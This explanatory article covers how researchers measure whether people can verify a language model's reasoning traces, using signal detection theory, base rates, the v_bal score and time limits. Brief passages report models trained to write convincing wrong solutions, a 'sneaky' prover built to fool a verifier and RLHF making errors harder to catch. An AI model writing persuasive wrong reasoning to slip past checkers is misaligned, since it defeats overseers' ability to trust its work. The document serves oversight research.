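# How to measure whether people can verify a model's reasoning

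## What does it mean for a person to verify a model's reasoning?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps form a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought after the prompting technique that *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced. Developers have since trained models to produce traces unprompted, and the traces have grown longer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues collected some traces with more than a thousand steps from a small model working on mathematics problems.

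*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct. The definition also applies to the steps behind the answer. A person, called the rater, reads the reasoning trace and gives a verdict, which researchers compare with a ground-truth label they have established independently. Verification accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label.

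Many answers are easy to look up, so nobody needs to read a model's steps to check them. Reading the steps is most useful when no answer key exists. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Errors like this occur in the steps, and an open problem has no known answer to check the conclusion against.

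Training methods give another reason to check a model's reasoning trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, rewards correct answers and proper formatting without directly considering the content of the trace. Such training favors steps that help the model reach the right answer, but does not directly favor steps that prove the answer is right.

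### A triangle with a wrong step

"Verify" covers several tasks, and a small example pulls them apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, discuss a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. With the kind of slip they describe, the trace might run like this:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides, and two of them are 5 cm and 12 cm.
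2. By the Pythagorean theorem, the square of the hypotenuse is 25 + 144 = 169.
3. The hypotenuse is therefore 16 cm.
4. Adding the hypotenuse of 13 cm to the other two sides gives 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

The answer, 30 cm, is right. Step 3 is wrong because the square root of 169 is 13, and step 4 uses 13 without a stated correction.

A reader who can repeat the whole argument to a friend, including the 16, has followed it but may not have checked any of it. Judging the final answer is a different task and may not involve the trace at all. A rater who remembers the 5-12-13 triangle will approve 30 cm before reaching step 2. Judging the reasoning means deciding whether the steps form a valid derivation, and these steps do not.

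Locating the error, or localisation, requires more than that verdict. A rater might correctly reject the trace for a bad reason, such as the theorem in step 2 looking unfamiliar, and researchers will only discover this if they ask the rater to name the faulty step. Even then, they have to decide in advance which answers count as correct. Step 3 contains the miscalculation, but a rater could fairly point to step 4, where 13 appears without explanation.

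A separate question is what caused the model to write 30. If it had followed its written steps literally, it would have added 16 and reached 33. Barez and colleagues conclude that in such cases the answer came from computations outside the written steps. The model may have memorised the triangle, but a reader cannot determine that from the text alone.

Testing whether a step affected the answer requires running the model. Du and colleagues rerun it many times from the text just before a step and again from the text just after it, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They define the step's advantage as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the probability once the model has added step a. In one geometry trace, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake, in wording too similar for a reader to tell which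 one affected the answer. One left the probability unchanged, but in the other the model found a sign error in the placement of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning

A right answer can rest on wrong reasoning, so researchers need to specify whether their ground truth labels the answer or the reasoning. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a solution to a school mathematics problem as correct when its final answer matches the known one. By that rule, the triangle trace is correct despite the error in step 3, so a careful rater who flags the step is scored as raising a false alarm, while a rater who skims and approves is scored as right. If the researchers label the steps instead, the careful rater is scored as right and the one who skims as wrong.

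A computer can assign answer labels, and they suit a study of whether people accept wrong answers. But the resulting score does not show that people can check reasoning.

How often the two labels differ depends on the task. The original chain-of-thought paper examined 50 correct answers and found only one, a mathematics solution marked "correct by chance", that rested on incorrect reasoning. The paper suggests that such luck is rare when the model has to produce a number from scratch, and more likely on its commonsense questions. On a yes-or-no question, even nonsensical reasoning has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer.

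The wrong step can also be much harder to see than an incorrect square root. Puduppully and colleagues use synthetic school problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem about the organs of manatees, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). To count the organs in one manatee, the model should add glands to ilea. If it adds manatees to ilea instead, the sum is still 39 and every later line is unaffected, so a rater checking the arithmetic with a calculator would find nothing wrong.

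A trace that program labels valid can also end in a wrong answer, because the program checks which quantities go into a step and whether the arithmetic is right, but not whether the step should have added or multiplied them. A "valid" label covers only what was checked, including when people assign the label by hand.

### Legibility and faithfulness

People often confuse two other properties of a trace with verifiability. The first is legibility, which researchers define in at least two ways. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use it to mean whether a human can follow the reasoning, and they state that a confused or mistaken trace can still be legible. They separately measure coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need. Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" for reasoning that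 is clear and easy enough to check that a reader would spot any error.

The narrower sense is more useful here, because if legibility is defined to include spotting errors, we can't test whether it helps people spot them. The triangle trace is very legible in this sense because it has four short steps in plain English, even though one of them is false. Clear writing may help a reader notice the false step, but it may also make the reader less careful, and it would take an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

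A proof can also be correct and verified by a machine when people cannot yet follow it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and two organisations, one of them the developer of Lean, confirmed the result. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof runs to millions of lines of code and came without a paper for human readers.

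Some mathematicians and computer scientists think a machine's approval is not enough reason to believe a theorem. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their work, and that the human attention this takes is strictly limited. This is a weak objection to the correctness of a Lean proof. It has more force for ordinary reasoning traces, which are written in everyday language and have no proof checker, so a person usually has to check them.

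Faithfulness, the other property, is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. It is separate from correctness. The annotator instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces for testing faithfulness, count a trace as faithful even if some steps contain factual or logical errors, as long as it truthfully represents the model's reasoning. A correct derivation can also be unfaithful. Suppose a model recalls that the perimeter is 30 cm and then writes out the textbook derivation, this time with 13 in step 3. The derivation proves the answer, and anyone who knows the theorem can check it, but it played no part in producing the answer.

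Fok and Weld even call faithfulness largely irrelevant when a person has to decide about a single case. In their example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route to the exit and highlights one. A person can check the route by tracing it, without knowing how the system found it. They compare the highlighted path to a certificate in computer science, a piece of evidence that makes a solution quick to check even when finding it takes very long. But a failed check doesn't show that the maze has no exit. If the path runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, the answer in the triangle example is still correct even though step 3 fails.

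Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this kind of checking "verifiability without transparency". They imagine an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and fails at least one, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a failure, whatever arguments the model gives for the schedule. An organiser who checks 5 of 20 requirements at random, without repeats or mistakes, has a one in four chance of catching a single conflict. Those odds are poor, but the organiser can calculate them without any theory of how the model works.

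Faithfulness matters again when the goal is to understand the model rather than to check a single answer. Fok and Weld grant that a faithful explanation may help with debugging, or with predicting how the model will do on new cases. Barez and colleagues accept that a doctor can use an unfaithful explanation to verify a diagnosis, but they warn that it can also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. People often confuse the two uses. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and it put 217 in the group whose methods or safety arguments treat the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. Those arguments fail if the traces are unfaithful, unlike arguments that rest on people having checked the steps.

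### The parts of an experiment

Measuring verification requires choosing the items, the property that the ground truth labels record, the raters, the information and tools they get, the time they have, and the question they answer. Each of these choices can change the result.

An item pairs a problem with a trace. Some traces contain the model's own errors, and others contain errors that researchers planted so that they would know exactly where the mistake is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses planted errors because natural ones are hard to control. It also separates the trace from its representation, the form in which the reader sees it. A model's reasoning could appear as a plain list of steps or as a plan followed by its execution, and a result for one layout may not hold for the other. Researchers also choose the base rate,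 the share of items that contain an error, and raters who can guess it may adjust how suspicious they are.

The ground-truth labels can themselves be wrong, so a rater who disagrees with one may be right. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked derivations that people had written as a reference standard. They used a language model to translate each step's conclusion into formal logic and a solver to test whether it followed from its premises. Of the 39 doubtful cases they finally analysed by hand, 21 were human reasoning errors, 7 were annotation errors in the dataset, and 11 came from the translation.

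Some raters can solve the problem themselves and may never need the model's reasoning trace. The coding scheme in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) has one category for students who check an AI system's answer by solving the problem themselves, and another for students who read through its steps looking for errors. Both groups may reach the same verdict, but only the second uses the trace. Researchers can test whether the trace helps by adding an answer-only condition, in which some raters see the question and the answer without the reasoning. If these raters judge the answer just as well, the trace did not make the other raters more accurate.

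Tools similarly make it less clear what a study measures. People who diagnosed long traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as too long and repetitive, and some turned to web search or their own knowledge. If a study allows search, it measures the person and the search engine together. Forbidding search makes the measurement cleaner, but people rarely verify reasoning without it in practice.

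A minute is plenty of time to check the triangle but almost useless for checking a thousand steps. Zhang and colleagues treat the reliability of a human check as a function of the person's effort, the person's expertise and the mental load of the check. They also cap the number of checks to allow for fatigue. A time limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how long and how hard the items were.

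In the triangle example, the rater's task depends on how the question is worded. The correct response to "Is the answer right?" is yes, to "Is the reasoning valid?" is no, and to "Which step is wrong?" is step 3. A rater who guesses will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only a quarter of the time when choosing among four steps. Lim and colleagues also have participants name the type of error from five options, three of which are decoys, to distinguish participants who have located the error from those who only suspect there is one.

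Measuring verification accuracy is slow and expensive because people have to read every trace and someone has to establish the ground truth first. Researchers and developers therefore often use a cheaper measurement in its place, called a proxy. Readability formulas compute a score from features such as word and sentence length. Readers can rate how clear a trace seems or how much they trust it, or choose which of several versions they prefer. Another language model can also do the rating, which makes it possible to judge thousands of traces. A proxy is useful only if people catch more of the real mistakes in traces that score well on it, without rejecting more of the sound reasoning.

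## How should raters' verdicts be scored?

The simplest score is verification accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish between two mistakes with different consequences. A rater who approves a wrong solution makes a false acceptance, which lets the error through. A rater who flags a correct solution raises a false alarm, which wastes time and may discard good work. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that raters approve, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that they flag.

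Researchers also use the hit rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that raters flag, or one minus the false-acceptance rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of correct solutions that raters approve. It gives wrong and correct solutions equal weight, however many of each a study contains.

Many papers report a "false positive" rate, and readers need to check which mistake it counts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses the term for false acceptance, which is when people judge a wrong output correct. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a clearly false objection to a clean copy of a paper. That paper also divides by the number of objections the system raised, which is unusual. After a change of prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false objections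 to machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total objections fell from 131 to 69.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "false positive" to describe a solution instead of a verdict, specifically one that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. The triangle trace with the 16 cm hypotenuse would count as one even if nobody had rated it.

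### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose rater A flags 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, while rater B flags 50% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones. B may be worse at telling them apart, or may just want stronger evidence before flagging a solution.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The theory assumes that each solution arouses some level of suspicion in the rater. Wrong solutions arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels for wrong and correct solutions overlap because some errors look harmless and some correct steps look odd. The rater flags a solution when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion.

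Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the two standard measures. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong solutions and that of correct ones, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between those averages. Both come from the same two rates:

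d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d' of 0 means the rater cannot tell wrong from right. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the rater flags readily.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
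|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions flagged (hit rate) | 80% | 50% |
| Correct solutions flagged (false-alarm rate) | 20% | 5% |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| c | 0 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy when 10% of items are wrong | 80% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy when 90% of items are wrong | 80% | 54.5% |

By this measure, A and B are almost equally good at telling wrong solutions from correct ones. They differ in their criterion, which is how suspicious they must be before they object. Balanced accuracy depends on both ability and criterion, and B's is 7.5 points lower mainly because of B's criterion.

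Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is independent of bias only if suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both correct and wrong solutions. This assumption could easily fail here. If a study mixes glaring slips with nearly invisible ones, suspicion will probably vary more among wrong solutions than among correct ones, and d' will then change with the rater's criterion. Researchers cannot detect this problem from yes-or-no verdicts, but they can ask for graded answers instead, say from 1 for "certainly wrong" to 6 for "certainly right". Each cut-off on the scale gives a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one criterion. An area of 0.5 means the rater cannot tell wrong from right, and an area of 1 means perfect separation.

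Small studies have another problem with d'. A rater who flags every wrong item has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate, and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N). With four wrong and four correct items, a perfect rater gets a d' of 2.30, and a single missed error lowers it to 1.82. With so few items, d' gives little information about an individual rater.

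### How the share of wrong items changes the result

Rater A is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong solutions, so A's accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate. Rater B is right on 95% of correct solutions but only 50% of wrong ones, so B's accuracy falls as the share of wrong solutions rises. When 10% of the solutions are wrong, B's accuracy is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 95% = 90.5%. When 90% are wrong, it is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%. B is more accurate than A whenever fewer than a third of the solutions are wrong, so researchers can reverse the ranking by changing the mix, even if neither rater changes.

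When 10% of items are wrong, a rater who approves everything unread scores 90%, which beats A and nearly matches B. When most items are wrong, a rater can score well by rejecting everything unread. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), nine of ten items were wrong, so this rater would score 90%.

Which rater an organisation should prefer depends on what each mistake costs. Among 1,000 solutions of which 100 are wrong, A lets 20 errors through and raises 180 false alarms, while B lets 50 through and raises 45. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, gives the formula for the best criterion. A rater should flag a solution when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong solution as from a correct one:

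β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of approving a correct solution, and V_H is the value of catching a wrong one. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_M is the cost of a miss.

If all four are equal and 10% of solutions are wrong, β* is 9. Since c = ln(β*)/d', a rater with A's sensitivity should then use a c of about 1.31. This would give almost 92% accuracy, the highest possible at that sensitivity, but catch only about a third of the errors. If a miss is instead nine times as bad as a false alarm, and correct verdicts have no value of their own, β* falls to 1 and A's criterion is best. When errors are rare and serious, scoring raters on plain accuracy therefore rewards them for flagging too few solutions. Counting only hits is no better, because raters can then get a perfect score by flagging everything.

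People adjust their behaviour to the base rate, unlike the raters described so far. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Each one compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with a standardised difference in c of 1.80. The difference in d' was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in c, so the true average may be lower than 1.80, but the direction was consistent.

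The shift can be large enough to defeat a common remedy, taking a majority vote of several people. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When it was 90%, they labelled more than half of the non-cancerous cells as cancerous. Majority votes of seven students made both kinds of error more often than individuals did. The same happens with three raters who are each independently right with probability p, if p is below one half, because their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is then less than p.

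These experiments used images, so the effect may not carry over to reading arguments. If it does, people who check a model that is usually right will miss a larger share of its errors than they did in a study where half the items were wrong. Their d' could be the same in both settings, so researchers should report c and the base rate along with d'.

### Judging the answer without the reasoning

A rater can score well on all of these measures without using the model's reasoning, so studies need an answer-only condition, in which raters see the answer but not the steps. The difference in accuracy between these raters and those who also see the steps is an estimate of what the steps contribute. People remember items they have already judged, so researchers usually show each person only one version of each item.

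Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, build a score called v_bal, for balanced verifiability, on this comparison. Their ground truth labels the final answer, so the score measures whether reasoning helps people judge answers. Each item gets one verdict from the answer alone and another with the reasoning, and the two can come from different raters. The first verdict sorts the items into four cells:

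| Cell | Model's answer | Answer-only verdict | Score of a rater who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP (true positive) | correct | accept | 1 |
| FN (false negative) | correct | reject | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| TN (true negative) | wrong | reject | 0 |
| FP (false positive) | wrong | accept | 0 |

"Positive" here means accepting the answer, so the FP cell holds false acceptances. Within each cell, Zhu and colleagues compute the share of right verdicts among raters who saw the reasoning, and v_bal is the plain average of the four shares:

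v_bal = ¼ × (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

A rater who accepts everything is always right in the two cells with correct answers and always wrong in the other two, so they score 0.5. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5. Balancing keeps the accept-everything rater from scoring 90% on a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, as they would with plain accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also intend the score to isolate the effect of the reasoning from the difficulty of the item, but it does not do that by itself. A rater who ignores the reasoning and is right with probability p on every item, independently of the answer-only verdict, is right with probability p in each of the four cells, so v_bal = ¼ × (p + p + p + p) = p. With p = 0.8, this rater scores 0.8. In the two cells where the answer-only verdict was wrong, accuracy appears to rise from 0 to 80%, but only because those items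 were judged a second time.

Another rater might ignore the reasoning and repeat the answer-only verdict. That rater would score 1 in two cells and 0 in the other two, for a v_bal of 0.5. The reasoning influenced neither rater, yet their scores differ by 0.3. To fix this, researchers could collect a second, independent answer-only verdict on every item, score it in the same four cells, and subtract the result from v_bal.

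### People and models on the same forty items

Zhu and colleagues ran a human study to test whether language models could replace human raters. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test and selected 40 model responses to problems from MATH500, a competition mathematics dataset. Each student judged eight responses with the reasoning shown and eight with only the answer. Students had at most four minutes per verdict and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged all 40 responses.

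| What the rater saw | Students' accuracy | Models' average accuracy | Model–student agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.836 | 0.550 | 0.065 |
| Answer only, with the model thinking first | – | 0.850 | 0.481 |
| Answer and reasoning | 0.809 | 0.848 | 0.501 |
| Answer and reasoning, with the model thinking first | – | 0.908 | 0.488 |

The students did slightly worse with the reasoning than without it, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications "do not always help and can hurt". Each condition had 152 verdicts, eight from each of 19 students. The accuracies correspond to 127 right verdicts without the reasoning and 123 with it. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse with the reasoning to 6 points better. A study of this size could reliably detect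 a difference of about 12 points, but detecting the observed difference of 2.6 points would take more than 3,000 verdicts per condition. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the same students and the same 40 items recur throughout.

So the study cannot show whether the reasoning helped or hurt these students. They judged answers well without it, probably because many could solve the problems themselves. That left little room for improvement, and the result may not apply to people who cannot. Zhu and colleagues also collected confidence ratings on a five-point scale, which would allow an ROC analysis, but they report a single accuracy figure per condition. That figure could conceal a rise in false acceptances if false alarms fell.

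The models' scores rise far more with the reasoning, from 0.550 to 0.848, but much of that gain comes from how Zhu and colleagues chose the items. They picked ten responses for each of the four cells (appendix) and assigned the cells using "direct" answer-only verdicts, which a model gave without thinking first (main text). In two of the four cells, that verdict is wrong by definition, so whichever model or combination of models supplied the verdicts was bound to get 20 of the 40 right.

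The paper does not state whose verdicts these were. The three models' answer-only accuracies on the selected items were 0.475, 0.525 and 0.650, close to the 0.5 that the selection imposed, so their average of 0.550 does not measure how well these models judge answers in general. The same models reached 0.850 on the same items when they could first write up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) of their own thinking, still without seeing the response's reasoning. A fairer estimate of what the supplied reasoning adds is about 6 points instead of 30, based on the rise from 0.850 to 0.908 when the models think first in both conditions.

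The selection also explains the low agreement, because the models' answer-only verdicts were right only about half the time on the chosen items. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With accuracies of 0.836 and 0.550, that is 0.534. If both accept about half the items, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.534 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.07, close to the reported 0.065.

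The same calculation predicts a kappa of 0.47 for answer-only verdicts with thinking (reported: 0.481) and 0.43 for verdicts with the reasoning (reported: 0.501). Most of the agreement arises because students and models are both usually right. When both see the reasoning, they agree only a little more than predicted, which might mean that the same solutions mislead them or only that some items are harder for everyone. A model that replaces human raters in a study of misleading reasoning needs to make the same mistakes as people, and these figures are weak evidence that it does.

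### What changes the balanced score

Zhu and colleagues' remaining results all come from the three model raters. These raters think first when they see only the answer but must reply at once when they see the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues chose this pairing because it agreed best with the students. The two verdicts therefore differ in effort as well as in information, so a rater might abandon a correct verdict because it no longer had space to work the problem out.

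Zhu and colleagues first looked at post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, from the base model through training on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, to the final release. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.324 to 0.882. They describe v_bal as stagnant over the same stages, but their appendix shows that it rose between the base model and the final release in all eight pairings of model and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.13.

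The rise came mostly from post-training making correct solutions easier to recognise. It did little to help raters detect errors. Averaged in pairs, the four cells show that the share of correct answers raters accepted rose by 14 to 27 points, while the change in the share of wrong answers they caught ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3.

Preference training had a more consistent effect. In all eight pairings, raters caught fewer of the wrong answers after this stage and accepted more of the correct ones. For Tulu on GSM8K, they caught 79% of wrong answers before and 71% after, and accepted 91% of correct answers before and 93% after. Calculated from these rates, d' falls from 2.18 to 2.06 and c rises from 0.27 to 0.47. In this example, raters mainly became more willing to accept answers. That fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that preference training makes wrong answers sound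 more convincing. But the model also solved more of the problems after this stage, so the remaining wrong answers may have come from harder questions.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of questions correctly and had a v_bal of 0.569, compared with 0.760 to 0.804 for the three least accurate models. Raters who saw the reasoning caught only 7% of the DeepSeek-V3 errors that were missed in the answer-only verdict.

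The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which had the highest v_bal of the seven models on MATH500 (0.833) with an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy is also a rough guide to model size here, because the "Qwen3" that Zhu and colleagues group with the frontier models is a version with only 8 billion parameters.

Half of v_bal comes from wrong answers, and strong models give few of them. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5% of its MATH500 responses, so half of its score depends on the other 1.5%. Those responses are probably to unusually hard questions, and a small rater may be unable to judge them however clearly the model writes. Any mistakes in the answer key would also have a large effect on that half of the score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work compare identical justifications across models to study how verifiability depends on both a justification's content and the model's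 capability.

Their rephrasing experiments avoid part of this problem because they keep the question and final answer the same. A model rewrote solutions as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language. On GSM8K, each style lowered v_bal for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. On MATH500, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.030. Rewriting the least confident responses to sound uncertain typically gained less than 0.02, and hedging every response often worked as well as hedging selectively.

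These differences are small compared with how much the score varies for the same model. The final Tulu model's v_bal on GSM8K is 0.839 in the post-training results, 0.788 in the comparison of models and 0.757 in the rephrasing results. That spread of 0.082 is as large as almost any effect of rephrasing.

Two methods did raise v_bal. For mathematics, "reflect-and-rephrase" has a model compare the solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem and write any doubts into the text. It raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 across the three models and two mathematics benchmarks, but did not help consistently on factual questions. "Oracle-rephrase", the method for factual questions, has a stronger model, Claude-Sonnet-4.5, check each claim. The model that rewrites the solution then inserts a visible note beside any claim that Claude judged false or could not verify. This raised v_bal by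 0.026 to 0.086.

Both methods give the rater the result of somebody else's checking. That may be very useful in practice, but it is different from making the original reasoning easier to check, and v_bal does not distinguish between the two. If a note stated the ground-truth label, any rater who believed it would get a perfect score of 1, even if the solution contained no reasoning.

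## What does a time limit on raters reveal?

Studies of verification often limit the time raters can spend on each item. Zhu and colleagues gave students four minutes to judge each mathematics solution, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gave raters between three and ten minutes, and Kirchner and colleagues gave raters 45 seconds.

One reason to limit raters' time is that reviewers at work are short of time too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are costly, expresses this shortage as a coverage ratio, C/(VL), where C is the reviewer time available, V is the number of outputs that need review, and L is the time one proper review takes. If 1,000 reasoning traces a day need five minutes each and an organisation has 40 hours of reviewer time a day, the ratio is 2,400/5,000, or 0.48. The reviewers can check about half of the traces properly,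 or spend less than two and a half minutes on each. Having less time per review can also lead to worse decisions. When a promotion reduces the hours patent examiners get per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

A short time limit also keeps raters from solving the problem themselves. Researchers want to know whether people could check a model more capable than they are, but the test problems need known answers, and most adults can solve a grade-school problem given enough time. The limit is an imperfect substitute for lack of ability, because an expert in a hurry still knows which step to check first, and someone who doesn't understand the subject may do no better with an extra hour.

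The third reason is that a study cannot show which solutions are easier to check if raters judge nearly all of them correctly. But accuracy can stay well below 100% without a tight time limit. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports no time limit for its 195 online participants, who each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions. They could use a calculator and took a median of 37.8 minutes, about three minutes per item. They still marked down 17% of the sound solutions and gave full marks to 20% of those with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer.

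### One limit gives one point on a curve

People and other animals make more mistakes when they decide faster, a pattern that *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces from insects to primates. People also differ in how they balance speed against accuracy, so *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns that neither measures ability on its own. A rater who takes two minutes and makes few mistakes may be no more skilled than one who takes 30 seconds and makes many. A shared deadline removes much of the choice between speed and accuracy, although raters can still answer early.

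The result still depends on where the researchers set the deadline. Salinas, Scerra and colleagues (2014), in *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, describe urgent choices that range from random to fully informed, depending on how long the viewer has had to process the stimulus. Psychologists often fit such data with a curve like this one, where t is the time allowed and d' is sensitivity:

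d'(t) = λ × (1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)), for t greater than δ

Before time δ, the rater can only guess. After that, sensitivity rises towards a ceiling, λ, and a larger τ means a slower rise. The invented numbers below describe a terse solution that omits some steps and a detailed one that includes them all.

| | Terse solution | Detailed solution |
|---|---|---|
| δ (guessing only) | 10 s | 30 s |
| τ (slowness of the climb) | 20 s | 40 s |
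| λ (ceiling) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| d' with a 45-second limit | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| d' with a two-minute limit | 1.49 | 2.68 |

Researchers who gave raters 45 seconds would conclude that the terse solution is easier to verify, but with two minutes they would conclude the opposite. They would have to test both limits to see that the result depends on the time allowed.

### Training a model against a small verifier

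Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the best-known experiment with a tight time limit. Its models are several generations old, so it matters today mainly for its design. They first trained a large model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

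As an alternative, they trained the model in a two-player game. The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, it was pretrained with about a thousandth of the large model's compute. The large model, called the prover, is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

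In each round of training, the researchers first train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then train a new prover against it. Only the training data carry over from one round to the next, so each verifier learns from the tricks of earlier sneaky provers, and the next sneaky prover has to find new ones.

To compute the prover's reward, the researchers take several solutions to the same problem in the same role and subtract their average score from each one. Call the result V′:

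reward = V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is above 0 and it does not fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so V′ is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is wrong and the second is right, a helpful prover gets −1.5 and 0.5 for them, while a sneaky prover gets 1.5 and −0.5. Either prover gets −1 for each of the other two, whether they are right or wrong. A helpful prover can therefore get a larger penalty for a correct solution that scores below average than for a wrong one that scores slightly above average.

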